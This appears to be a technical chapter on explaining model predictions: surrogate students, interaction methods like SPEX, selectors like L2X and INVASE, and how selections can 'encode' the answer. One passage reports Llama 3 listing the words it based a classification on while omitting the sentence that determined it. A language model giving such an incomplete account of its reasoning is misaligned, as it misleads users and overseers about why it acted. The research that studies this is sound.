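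Deleting one sentence at a time gives both sentences a score of zero, as happened with "captivating" and "wonderful", so a user might conclude that the response did not come from the prompt.

The linear coefficients also don't distinguish this prompt from one where the model needs both sentences, for example because one gives the day and the other the month.

| | Either sentence suffices | Both are needed |
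|---|---|---|
| Output with neither, one or both visible | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Intercept of the best linear student | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Coefficient of each sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of variance explained | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value of each sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output when one disappears | 0 | 1 |
| Coefficient of an added interaction term | −1 | +1 |

More repetition makes the fit worse. If any one of n sentences is enough to produce the response, each coefficient is 1/2^(n−1) and the student explains n/(2^n − 1) of the variance. With five such sentences, each coefficient is 0.06 and the student explains 16% of the variance. A sparsity penalty could easily set all five coefficients to zero, although the sentences together fully determine the response.

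### Students with interaction terms

Adding a product term solves the two-sentence problem. If m₁ and m₂ are 1 when their sentences are visible and 0 when they are withheld, the output is m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂. The coefficient of −1 on the product shows that the sentences are redundant, while a positive coefficient would show that they do more together than separately. The difficulty is that a prompt with 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, each of which is a possible term.

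Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, make this manageable by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Their student is a sum of terms of the form

F(T) × (−1)^(number of visible features in T)

where T is a set of features and F(T) is its coefficient. In the two-sentence example, F is 0.75 for the empty set and −0.25 for each sentence and for the pair. Since (−1)^m equals 1 − 2m when m is 0 or 1, the term for the pair contains −0.25 × 4 × m₁m₂, which is the −1 from before. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, of the kind that lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. The pattern of outputs then reveals which sets have large coefficients, without a search through all of them.

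The number of masks is about 3,840 times the logarithm of the number of features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ProxySPEX* that this is roughly 20,000 masks for 100 features. Kang and colleagues tested the students on 10,000 new masks per input, using film reviews and two sets of questions about texts, and measured R², the share of variance explained. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the outputs up to 20% better than methods that don't model interactions. On short inputs, methods that check every possible interaction did about as well, but their running time grew rapidly with length.

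For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the methods without interactions assigned "never" and "fails" separate positive effects on the review's sentiment, while SPEX found that the effect came from the pair. In a 128-sentence text, SPEX also found the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. This match is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but the evidence about the model comes from the R² on new masks.

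Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the original puzzle too well. Replacing those four words would be a simple way to test this.

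ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same accuracy. Butler and colleagues noticed that interactions among many features usually come with interactions among fewer of them. If three words matter together, for example, pairs of them tend to matter too. When they dropped one feature from a strong interaction in reviews and captioned images, more than 80% of the resulting sets were also among the strongest. Decision trees suit this pattern because they split on one feature and then split each branch on others that matter there. ProxySPEX fits a series of small trees to the model's outputs on random masks. For n features, it uses between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. It then converts the trees into the same kind of terms that SPEX uses and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough.

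On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than the lasso across four datasets. The lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew, because a weighted sum cannot represent an interaction no matter how much data it is fitted to. But the trees did worse in simulations where large interactions came without smaller ones. For example, if the output depends on whether exactly one of two sentences is visible, neither sentence has an effect on average, so splitting on either one alone does not improve a tree's predictions.

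Butler and colleagues also mention that SHAP scores can have an R² below zero on such tests, which is worse than always predicting the average. Even correct Shapley values can do this. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of three sentences is visible and 0 otherwise. Each sentence then has a Shapley value of 1/3. A student with those coefficients and an intercept of zero matches the output when all three sentences are visible or all are hidden, but its R² over random masks is −0.90. Shapley values divide up the output on the full input and are unsuitable for predicting the output when half the input is missing.

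*SurrogateSHAP*, a 2026 successor by Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, returns to Shapley values. It also fits trees to the outputs for sampled subsets, but it keeps the whole set of trees because discarding small terms can lose complicated interactions. It then calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly, though any mismatch between the trees and the teacher remains. Its features are the people who contributed training images to an image generator, so its results are weak evidence about prompts. In the date example, even perfect Shapley values would be 0.5 and 0.5, which again hides the redundancy.

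### Scoring a sentence given the rest of the prompt

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, want repetition to earn no extra credit. Their method, RISE, scores each part of a prompt by

I(C_i ; T | all other parts)

and divides by the total over all parts. Here C_i is the part, T is the model's output, and I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much C_i reveals about the output to someone who already knows the rest of the prompt.

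The RISE paper illustrates its aim with a person asking for directions to a café. If two people give the same correct advice, the explanation should credit the first and give the second almost nothing. But the paper also proves that RISE gives both exact duplicates a score of zero, because each reveals nothing once the other is known. If the date of the meeting appears twice in the same words, RISE credits neither sentence, which is also what happens when sentences are deleted one at a time.

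On 30 GPT-2 examples, RISE and one-at-a-time deletion scored the same on both reported measures. On 20 examples with repeated or paraphrased text, RISE spread less credit over duplicates than deletion did, but its rankings were much less stable, with a correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.81 for deletion. Sengupta and colleagues regard the instability as intended, since RISE moves credit away from copies. With so few examples, this effect is hard to distinguish from noise in the estimates.

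A RISE score of zero means that the model's prediction doesn't depend on this sentence as long as everything else stays. Testing whether the prediction depends on the information itself requires removing all the copies together. Sengupta and colleagues define a version of their score for groups, and treating the two date sentences as one feature would give that feature full credit. Grouping sentences this way requires knowing which ones belong together, and one way to find them is to look for a negative interaction in SPEX or ProxySPEX.

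### Settings and signs of a bad fit

These methods require choosing the number of masks, how to draw and weight them, and how many coefficients to allow. The easiest check is to repeat the procedure with new random masks. In the date example, the coefficients of a linear student fitted to 32 masks would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, which would fall to 0.04 with 128 masks. The model always gives the same output for the same mask, so all of this variation comes from the student's inability to fit the outputs. If a linear student could fit them exactly, a few different masks would be enough to determine its coefficients.

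Too much sparsity can also make the explanation unstable. If LIME is limited to one word and two are equally important, which one appears depends on the random masks. When the top features change between runs, a user can add masks or allow more coefficients. If the list still changes, the features may be interchangeable, and reporting them together is better.

Stable coefficients can still be wrong. With unlimited masks, the linear student in the date example would give 0.5 and 0.5 every time and still mispredict every output. A user therefore also needs to set some masks aside, fit the student without them and check how well it predicts their outputs. The fit on the masks used to train the student, which Ribeiro and colleagues suggested reporting, can be misleading. With 98 sentences and 32 masks, a linear student without a penalty can usually match all 32 outputs exactly and still predict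 new ones badly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend using held-out masks to decide whether to trust the scores.

The choice of fit measure also matters. In the date example, the rank correlation between the predicted and real outputs is high (0.82), even though the student is wrong about the effect of removing one sentence. If the user wants to know this effect, the held-out masks should include some that hide only one or two sentences. A low fit on these masks with a reasonable fit on random masks suggests redundancy, and the user can then try a student with interactions.

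A good fit does not determine which method to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of this disagreement comes from choosing different definitions of what it means for a feature to be absent, and using more masks will not remove it. They propose that anyone publishing attribution scores also report these choices.

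Testing the student on held-out masks also can't show whether the teacher's outputs on masked inputs are meaningful. A student may predict perfectly that the teacher will label a photograph with black squares a "crossword puzzle". Someone can also build a teacher that behaves differently on masked inputs to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations, as a later section describes.

All of this computation explains only one prediction. LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one image prediction by Google's Inception network. ContextCite multiplies the computation for a response by about 32, although it can reuse the same runs for every statement in that response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that a linear student of this kind is specific to one example, so the next prompt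 needs new runs and a new student. Other methods do most of the computation in advance, either by learning to produce Shapley values for any input or by training a selector.

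## Training a selector together with the student

A selector takes a complete input and outputs a mask, which serves as the explanation of the teacher's prediction. Developers train the selector together with a student because no dataset lists the right masks. The student predicts the teacher's output from the features the mask leaves visible, and the prediction error trains both networks. If the selector hides features that matter, the student's predictions get worse, and the next update makes the selector more likely to leave those features visible.

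Lei and colleagues trained a selector and a student together in 2016, according to *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022). Their students were text classifiers that read only a short extract of each document, and there was no teacher to explain. In *Learning to Explain* (2018), Chen and colleagues used the same arrangement to explain an existing model.

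### The objective of L2X

L2X needs a measure of how much the selected features reveal about the teacher's output. Let Y be a class drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities for the full input, so that Y is "positive" 95% of the time if the teacher gives that class 0.95. The measure is the mutual information

I(X_S ; Y) = E[ log ( p(X_S, Y) / ( p(X_S) p(Y) ) ) ]

The mutual information between the selected features X_S and the class Y is zero when they are independent, and it grows as the features reveal more about the class. The user sets k, the number of features selected per input, and L2X searches for the selector that maximises the mutual information.

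Dividing p(X_S, Y) by p(X_S) gives p(Y | X_S), so the mutual information equals E[log p(Y | X_S)] minus E[log p(Y)]. The selector cannot change the second term. Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector picks, for each input x, the subset S with the smallest value of

E[ log ( 1 / p(Y | x_S) ) | x ]

This is the average number of bits needed to tell someone the teacher's class if they can already see x_S. For example, a class that has probability 1/8 given the visible features takes three bits.

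The difficulty is that nobody knows p(Y | x_S) exactly. L2X replaces it with the student's prediction, q(Y | x_S). For any student,

E[ log p(Y | x_S) ] − E[ log q(Y | x_S) ] = KL( p ‖ q ) ≥ 0

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the averages are over classes drawn from p(Y | x_S). The student's average log-probability is therefore a lower bound on the true one, and the two are equal only when the student is exactly right. Either a better student or a better selection raises E[log q(Y | X_S)], which is why L2X can train both networks to maximise it.

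L2X uses one student network for all subsets of features and replaces the hidden features with zeros. Each subset could in principle have its own student, but choosing four patches out of 49 already gives 211,876 subsets. L2X's masks depend on the input, which can make an explanation misleading, as the next section explains.

### Making the choice of features differentiable

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the error changes when each of the network's settings changes slightly. A selector that picks the ten highest-scoring words has almost no useful gradient, because raising one word's score slightly usually leaves the same ten words selected and the error unchanged.

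The Gumbel-softmax relaxation gets around this. Suppose first that the selector has to pick a single feature, and gives feature i the probability p_i. For each feature, the program draws a number u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes G_i = −log(−log u_i), known as Gumbel noise. The feature with the largest log p_i + G_i is then feature i with probability exactly p_i. All the randomness now comes from noise that does not depend on the selector, but taking the largest value is still an abrupt choice. The program therefore replaces it with

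C_i = exp( (log p_i + G_i) / τ ) / Σ_j exp( (log p_j + G_j) / τ )

These values are positive, add up to 1 and change smoothly with the selector's probabilities. The temperature τ sets how close they are to a choice in which one value is 1 and the rest are 0. For example, if three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, the second word is chosen. At a temperature of 1, the three values are 0.43, 0.53 and 0.04. At 0.1, the temperature that Chen and colleagues used, they are 0.11, 0.89 and almost zero.

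To pick k features, L2X repeats the draw k times with new noise and gives each feature the largest of its k values. The resulting soft mask V multiplies the input. In the example, the student would receive the second word's vector at 89% of its normal size. Because the mask contains fractions, the gradient only approximates the one for a real choice of features. A lower temperature reduces the mismatch but makes the gradients more erratic.

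The k draws are independent, so several can pick the same feature. If the selector gives ten words a probability of 0.1 each, ten draws will pick 6.5 different words on average. The student therefore mostly trains on fewer words than the finished explanation contains.

The final objective is to maximise

E_{X,ζ} [ Σ_y f_y(X) log g_y( V(θ, ζ) ⊙ X ) ]

over the selector's settings θ and the student's settings. Here ζ is the Gumbel noise, f_y(X) is the teacher's probability for class y on the full input, and g_y is the student's probability for that class. This is the cross-entropy from the earlier training objective with its sign reversed, except that the mask now comes from the selector. Each training step takes a batch of unlabelled inputs with the teacher's outputs and updates both networks. Once training is over, the program drops the noise and shows the k features with the highest scores.

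### How well L2X's selections work

Chen and colleagues first used four synthetic datasets whose relevant features they knew. In one, the label depended on the product of two features, neither of which carries any information about the label on its own. In another, a switch feature determined which of two groups of four features affected the label. They trained a neural network on each dataset and compared L2X with five other methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, by how highly each method ranked the relevant features in 10,000 inputs.

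L2X did best on the switch data and on a dataset with a non-linear sum of four features. It tied for best on the product data, and every method did nearly perfectly on the fourth dataset. However, Chen and colleagues set k to the true number of relevant features, which a user with real data would not know.

The tests on real data used film reviews and handwritten digits. For the reviews, there were two teachers to explain, a convolutional network that reads short runs of words and a network that reads a review sentence by sentence. The digits were images of threes and eights, divided into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, and the teacher classified 99.7% of the 1,984 test images correctly. The table shows how often the teacher, or human readers, given only the selected features, chose the same class that the teacher had chosen from the full input.

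| Input | Features shown | Teacher | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, by word | 10 words | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| Film reviews, by sentence | 1 sentence | 84–85% | 77.4% |
| Threes and eights | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not tested |

The human figures come from 500 reviews, each judged by several crowd workers. Both review results are well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Reviews average 10.7 sentences, so one sentence is a small part of a review.

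The teacher's column comes from running the teacher with the hidden parts of the input set to zero. This test doesn't use the student, so high agreement shows that selections made to suit the student also work on the teacher. A later section covers the weaknesses of testing with zeros.

Chen and colleagues gave no scores for other methods on these three tasks, so it is hard to tell how difficult the tasks are. Li Tan's *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* (2025) compares methods on the same pair of digits. With four patches, L2X preserved the classification for 94.0% of images. Choosing the patches by the size of the teacher's gradients preserved it for 86.6%, and a related method, Grad-CAM, for 80.2%. Good selection therefore makes a difference, although even a simple method preserves the classification for most images.

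### Letting the number of features vary

A one-line review that calls a film "wonderful" may need only one word of explanation, while a review with mixed feelings may need twenty. L2X shows ten words for both. Yoon et al. (2019), in *INVASE*, removed the fixed number and charged a price for each feature instead. Their method minimises

E_X [ KL( p(Y | X) ‖ p(Y | X_S) ) + λ |S| ]

where |S| is the number of selected features and λ is the price. The first term differs from the cross-entropy in L2X only by an amount that the selector cannot change, so the two methods measure the quality of a selection in the same way.

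Adding a feature is worthwhile if it reduces the divergence by more than λ. In the earlier example, the teacher gives "positive" a probability of 0.05 for "not good" and 0.95 for a plain "good", which averages to 0.77 when only "good" is visible. For a negated review, showing only "good" leaves a divergence of 1.21, which adding "not" removes. For a plain review, showing only "good" leaves a divergence of 0.12, which adding the preceding word removes. If λ is between 0.12 and 1.21, the best explanation therefore has two words for the negated review and one for the plain review.

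The selector in INVASE gives each feature its own probability, π_i, and the program flips a separate biased coin for each one. The probability of a complete mask m is

π(m) = Π_i π_i^{m_i} (1 − π_i)^{1 − m_i}

The student receives a mask of real zeros and ones, so no gradient can pass through it to the selector. INVASE uses a *score-function gradient*, also known as REINFORCE, which needs only the loss L(m) that each mask produces. Since ∇π(m) equals π(m) ∇ log π(m), the gradient of the average loss is

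∇ Σ_m π(m) L(m) = E_m [ L(m) ∇ log π(m) ]

The program can estimate the right-hand side by drawing a mask, measuring the loss and multiplying. If the selector computes each π_i with the logistic function, the last factor for feature i is m_i − π_i. Over many draws, features that tend to be visible when the loss is low become more likely to be selected.

These estimates are correct on average but very noisy. Suppose there is one feature, shown half the time, and the loss is 1.0 when it is visible and 1.2 when it is hidden. The estimate is 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 when the feature is visible and 1.2 × (−0.5) = −0.6 when it is hidden. The true gradient is their average, −0.05, so the selector should show the feature more often. Each estimate is at least ten times too large in magnitude, and half of them have the wrong sign. The noise is worse with 231 words, because every word's update uses the same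 loss, which also depends on which of the other 230 words are shown.

Subtracting a number that does not depend on the mask reduces the noise without changing the average, because m_i − π_i averages to zero. INVASE trains a third network, the baseline, on complete inputs and subtracts its loss from the student's loss. If the baseline's loss is 0.9 in the example, the two estimates become 0.05 and −0.15. Their average is still −0.05, but their standard deviation falls from 0.55 to 0.10.

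In the version in Yoon's (2020) dissertation, *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, the student and the baseline both learn from true labels. To explain a teacher, a developer can instead train the student on the teacher's outputs and use the teacher as the baseline, since it already predicts from the full input.

### What the flexibility costs

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) compared INVASE and L2X on synthetic data with 11 features, using 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing. On one dataset, three features mattered for half of the inputs and five for the other half. INVASE selected 90% of the relevant features, and only 4% of its selections were irrelevant. L2X, set to select five features, selected 44% of the relevant ones, and 65% of its selections were irrelevant.

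The fixed number explains only part of this gap. On inputs where three features matter, a method that must select five will pick at least two irrelevant ones, so at least 20% of its selections over the whole dataset will be irrelevant. But L2X also found only 30% of the relevant features, while INVASE found all of them, on a dataset where the label depended on the product of two features and k was correctly set to two. Chen and colleagues had reported that L2X tied for first on almost the same problem. The training set-up therefore probably matters a great deal, and a result from one implementation of L2X may be a poor guide to how another performs.

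Training INVASE and explaining the test data took 1 hour and 19 minutes, compared with three seconds for L2X. Network size cannot account for the difference, since INVASE had less than twice as many parameters. Ellinson and colleagues attribute INVASE's slowness to its training method, which cannot send gradients from the student to the selector.

*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) reports that score-function training was also "quite unstable" on text, with results that varied widely. The paper keeps a separate probability for each sentence but draws the masks with a two-way version of Gumbel-softmax, which gives each sentence a value between 0 and 1. A developer can therefore let the number of features vary without using score-function gradients. Those gradients are still useful when the student has no gradients of its own, as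 with a collection of decision trees, because they require only the student's loss.

### A selector without a student

Li Tan's 2025 method keeps the selector, the fixed k and the Gumbel-softmax draws from L2X, but has no student. It maximises

I(X_S ; Y | X_rest)

where X_rest contains the features that the selector leaves out. L2X asks for features that reveal the teacher's output on their own. Li Tan's objective favours features that reveal something the remaining features do not. Like RISE, which uses the same quantity, it gives no credit to either of two sentences that repeat each other, whereas L2X with k set to one can choose either. With k set to two, the conditional measure can credit the pair.

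The program estimates the measure by comparing every pair of examples in a training batch. It builds tables of the similarities between their selected features, between their remaining features and between their outputs, then calculates entropies from the tables' eigenvalues. This avoids the errors of an imperfect student, but the computing time grows with the cube of the batch size.

On images of threes and eights with four patches, the new method preserved the teacher's classification 95.1% of the time, compared with 94.5% for INVASE and 94.0% for L2X. The lead over INVASE is small, since the standard deviations over five runs were 0.6 or 0.7 points. The gaps were wider for colour photographs of birds and trucks. With 40% of pixels visible, the new method scored 78.5%, INVASE 75.2% and L2X 66.1%.

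These scores measure whether the selected patches are enough to reproduce the classification, which is closer to what L2X optimises than to the new objective. A more direct test would remove the selected patches and measure how much the teacher's output changes. Li Tan also calls the selected features causal, but that claim depends on an assumed causal graph, which the accuracy scores do not test.

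### Choices for the developer

One way to limit a selector is to fix the number of features it selects, k. Every explanation then has a known length, and the effect of changing k is easy to plot. In Li Tan's tests on the digits 3 and 8, going from four patches to six raised L2X's agreement from 94.0% to 96.7%, while going from six to eight added only 1.2 points, so a user might reasonably stop at six. However, each value of k requires a new training run, and the same k has to be used for easy and difficult inputs.

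A penalty per visible feature lets the number of features shown vary with the input, but it is harder to set. Senetaire and colleagues note that the best λ is difficult to find, and that with no penalty the selector can show everything. If the penalty is too high, the selector may hide everything. Sun (2022) met this problem in *Toward Causal-Aware RL* when adapting INVASE to find which of an agent's possible actions affect its task. This probably happens because the student predicts poorly at first, so showing it features brings little benefit but adds to the penalty immediately, and once everything is hidden, the student has no features to learn from.

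Sun's remedy is to start λ at zero and raise it during training. Another version penalises the selector for departing from a target share of features, and gradually lowers that share from one half to zero. Ellinson and colleagues raise the penalty in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, so halfway through training it is a quarter of its final value. In their tests, this gave a lower final loss than using the full penalty from the start.

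The size of the features also matters. There are roughly 10^95 ways to choose 64 of the 784 pixels in a digit, but only 211,876 ways to choose four patches covering the same area. Larger units make the selector's task easier and the result easier to read, but they may include material the teacher did not use. A selected sentence, for example, does not show which of its words affected the prediction. For text, Lei and colleagues compromised by selecting single words and adding a penalty that favours adjacent words, so the explanation tends to consist of phrases.

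The student's capacity affects the explanation, even though users never see the student, because the selector's gradients come through the student and teach the selector to choose features the student can use. In the ten-word experiment, Chen and colleagues used a student that averages the vectors of the visible words, so it can't distinguish "good, not boring" from "boring, not good". The teacher reads three words at a time and can tell them apart. Training with such a student pushes the selector toward words with a clear sentiment, such as "captivating", over phrases whose meaning depends on word order. When training L2X, Li Tan gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, which avoided this mismatch.

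The selector needs enough capacity to identify which features matter in each input. If it is too simple, it may choose nearly the same features every time, such as the centre of every image. But a selector that can predict the teacher's output may also be able to signal that output to the student through its choice of features.

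## How a selection can give away the answer

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and let it select one of the 784 pixels in each image. Given only that pixel, L2X's student named the right digit for 96.0% of the test images, almost as many as a network given every pixel (97.8%). They then gave the same pixels to their evaluator model, EVAL-X, which they had trained on randomly masked images without L2X's selector. EVAL-X named the right digit for 11.4% of the images, about what it would get by naming the same digit every time.

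The selector receives the whole image, so it can identify the digit. If it selects a single pixel in a different position for each digit, the student only has to learn which position stands for which digit, even though the pixel's brightness alone couldn't distinguish all ten. The user then gets one dot as the explanation, although the dot has nothing to do with the digit's shape. This is called *encoding*, which means that the choice of features reveals something about the output that their values do not.

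The experiment included two other jointly trained methods, INVASE and BASE-X. BASE-X is a control trained like REAL-X, except that its selector and student train together. REAL-X, described in the next section, trains its student on random masks.

| Method | Student's accuracy | EVAL-X's accuracy on the same pixels | Student's AUROC | EVAL-X's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 0.998 | 0.561 |
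| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 0.996 | 0.883 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 0.996 | 0.899 |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 0.997 | 0.989 |

BASE-X and REAL-X make the most informative comparison, because they differ only in how the student trains. BASE-X marked some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting a few pixels or none at all. The cause of INVASE's low score is less certain. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation with so many features. The 11.4% for L2X is also rough, because EVAL-X had to extrapolate from coin-flip masks, which almost never show just one of the 784 pixels.

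The same gap appeared on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's student was right for 75.0% of the X-rays and EVAL-X for 54.0%, which is barely better than guessing.

### One feature can be enough to name the class

Jethani and colleagues prove that encoding can be the best solution to the joint training objective, so better training would not remove it. In their first lemma, they assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty rises with every feature shown. In the best joint solution under these conditions, the selector shows the student at most one feature.

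The proof constructs a code that assigns each class its own feature, which is possible because there are enough features. Since the input determines the label, a selector that reads the complete input can identify the class, show its assigned feature and hide the rest. The student maps the visible feature back to its class and assigns that class a probability of 1. The prediction loss is then zero, its minimum, so showing a second feature would only increase the penalty.

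Showing nothing can also give away the answer. For film reviews, the selector could show no words when the class is "positive" and one arbitrary word when it is "negative". If the classes are equally common, the average explanation is half a word long and the student is always right.

A method that explains a teacher's chosen class always meets the lemma's first condition, because the teacher computes that class from the input. Real labels may not meet it, because they are often noisy. If the student has to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, the selector can encode those too. A 231-word review has 232 masks that show at most one word, and only 101 are needed to represent every whole percentage from 0 to 100. A single word could therefore convey the teacher's probability of "positive" to the nearest percent. There are 26,797 masks that show at most two words, enough for the nearest hundredth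 of a percent. A further lemma proves that such a code exists in general, but not that it is the best solution, which depends on the size of the penalty.

L2X selects a fixed number of features instead of using the penalty, which leaves even more room for a code. In the experiment with threes and eights, its choice of four patches could carry up to 17.7 bits, while telling the two digits apart takes one bit. L2X could still choose informative patches, but its objective does not favor them over a code that predicts equally well.

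### Why switch features disappear

A selector can also hide an important feature while showing others that matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin in the blood indicates heart injury. If its level is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the patient's risk. If the level is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin is a *switch feature* because it determines which other features matter.

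An explanation should therefore show the troponin level along with the relevant image. But a student trained jointly with the selector doesn't need the troponin level as an input. If the selector shows the heart images only when troponin is abnormal, the student can infer that the level is abnormal whenever those images are visible.

The second lemma applies this reasoning to any decision tree in which each branch ends in a different set of features. If a selector shows the switch features along with the features at the end of the branch, its student predicts as well as possible. A second selector shows only the features at the end. Each set belongs to one branch, so the student can still identify the branch and make the same predictions. The second selector scores better because its explanation is shorter and so has a lower penalty.

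This argument proves that the intended explanation is not the best solution. The lemma also states that the best solution leaves out the switch features, but the proof compares only these two selectors. A third selector might use an even shorter code, which could include a switch feature as an arbitrary signal.

The synthetic datasets from the earlier comparison of EVAL-X with 2,048 separate models contain a switch feature of this kind. On one of them, INVASE's student reached an AUROC of 0.803, while the separate models reached only 0.767 from the same selections. Each separate model was trained on one fixed subset of features, so it could not use the choice of subset as a clue. The difference is consistent with INVASE's student using that clue.

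### Where the argument for L2X goes wrong

In their proof about the best selector, Chen and colleagues treat p(Y | x_S) as a fixed table, with one entry for each subset and each set of values. The selector can then choose the best entry for each input separately, because its choice for one input doesn't change the entries for the others. However, the selector chooses S using the whole input, so the choice is evidence about the hidden features. Someone who knows how the selector works should use p(Y | x_S, M = m), where M is the selector's mask and m is the mask that shows S. These probabilities change whenever the selector changes, so the best choice for one input can depend on the choices for others.

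The student learns these probabilities, because all its training masks come from the selector. The average log-probability it can reach is

E[ log p(Y | x_S, M = m) ] = E[ log p(Y | x_S) ] + E[ KL( p(Y | x_S, M = m) ‖ p(Y | x_S) ) ]

The first term on the right measures how well the visible values predict the class. The second measures how much the choice of features adds to that prediction, and is never negative. Joint training maximises the sum, so it rewards a selector for encoding just as much as for finding informative features. In the one-pixel experiment, nearly all of the student's success came from the second term. Covert and colleagues note that L2X's interpretation in terms of information holds only if the student's output equals p(Y | x_S).

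In the earlier example, the student learned to output 0.05 for "good" because it saw that word alone only when the review contained "not good". If the selector shows only "film" for reviews with a plain "good", the student can learn to output 0.95 for "film". Its predictions are then exact and every explanation has one word, but the selector gives "good" as the reason for a negative classification.

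*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) finds the same problem in tests that hide part of an image and measure how well a model can still classify it. If the hidden area has a different shape for each class, the shape alone can reveal the class. Filling the hidden area with other pixels removes this clue only if the model can no longer detect where that area was.

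### A definition of encoding

The problem is easy to see in these examples, but a general test needs a definition. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives one. Let E_S equal 1 if the selector chooses the subset S for an input, and 0 otherwise. An explanation method encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label Y still depends on E_S when the values x_S are known.

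They prove that this is equivalent to two conditions that must hold together:

- The visible values do not already determine that the selector would choose S, so p(E_S = 1 | x_S) is below 1.
- Among inputs with the same values x_S, the label has a different distribution when the selector chooses S than when it chooses another subset.

A method that always shows the same features fails the first condition, so it never encodes, although its explanations may be useless. A method that chooses between two features using random noise meets the first condition, because the visible value doesn't reveal why that feature was chosen. It doesn't meet the second, because the noise is unrelated to the label.

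If a method does not encode, p(y | x_S, E_S = 1) equals p(y | x_S). A user can then interpret the visible values without knowing how the selector works. Puli and colleagues describe this as "what you see is what you get". The label can come from the data or from a teacher, so the definition applies to both kinds of explanation.

Under this definition, encoding does not require a student. Joint training rewards encoding, but any method that reads the full input before choosing what to show can encode. Puli and colleagues construct a model that predicts correctly using attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes. A switch feature determines where the attention goes, so a method that shows the feature with the most attention encodes.

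*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a similar definition of what it calls *label leakage*, which occurs when knowing which selector made a selection changes the probability of the label. It distinguishes this from *feature leakage*, in which the selection reveals information about the hidden features.

### Three kinds of encoding

Puli and colleagues describe three kinds of encoding. In *position-based encoding*, the selector uses the location or identity of a feature as a code. They imagine a method that explains predictions of whether a patient has bacterial pneumonia or a cold. It shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and their hair colour if it is not. Neither feature is relevant to the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the diagnosis from which one is shown. L2X's single pixels are an example of this kind of encoding.

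In *prediction-based encoding*, the selector predicts the answer and then selects a feature that would suggest that answer on its own. For example, a review might read "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The review is classified as negative because of "not great", but "terrible" is a stronger sign of a negative review in general. A selector that shows "terrible" therefore supports the right answer with a word about the reviewer's day. This is harder to notice than a stray pixel, because the word seems to fit the classification.

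*Marginal encoding* leaves out a switch feature, as in the troponin example. Puli and colleagues found it in explanations by Llama 3, a language model. They wrote reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model to classify the sentiment and list every word on which it had based its selection. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. This happened even though the prompt had asked for those words and no selector had been trained with a student.

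Some of these kinds of encoding are more harmful than others. A user learns nothing about the disease from the pneumonia explanation. With marginal encoding, the visible features do affect the output, and someone who only wants to know which adjective described the film gets the right answer. But the explanation misleads a user who concludes that nothing else mattered.

### A rule with three bits

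Puli and colleagues use an example small enough to work out every probability by hand. The input has three independent bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label y equals a with probability 0.9 and 1 − a with probability 0.1. If c = 0, y depends on b in the same way. The selector shows only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0.

Suppose the explanation shows a = 1. Half of all inputs with a = 1 have c = 1, and for those the probability that y = 1 is 0.9. In the other half, y follows b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability is 0.5. The value of a therefore gives

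p(y = 1 | a = 1) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

But the selector shows a only when c = 1, so someone who knows the rule can predict y = 1 with probability 0.9. If the selector had chosen b, the probability given a = 1 would be 0.5. Both conditions for encoding hold, because a = 1 does not reveal which bit the selector will show, and the choice changes the probability of the label.

The visible values contribute −0.441 to the student's log-probability, using natural logarithms, and the choice of feature adds 0.116. The total is −0.325, the same as with all three bits visible. An explanation that also showed c would not encode, because the visible value of c would determine the selection. It would give the same predictions but use two features, so a penalty on the number of features would lower its score.

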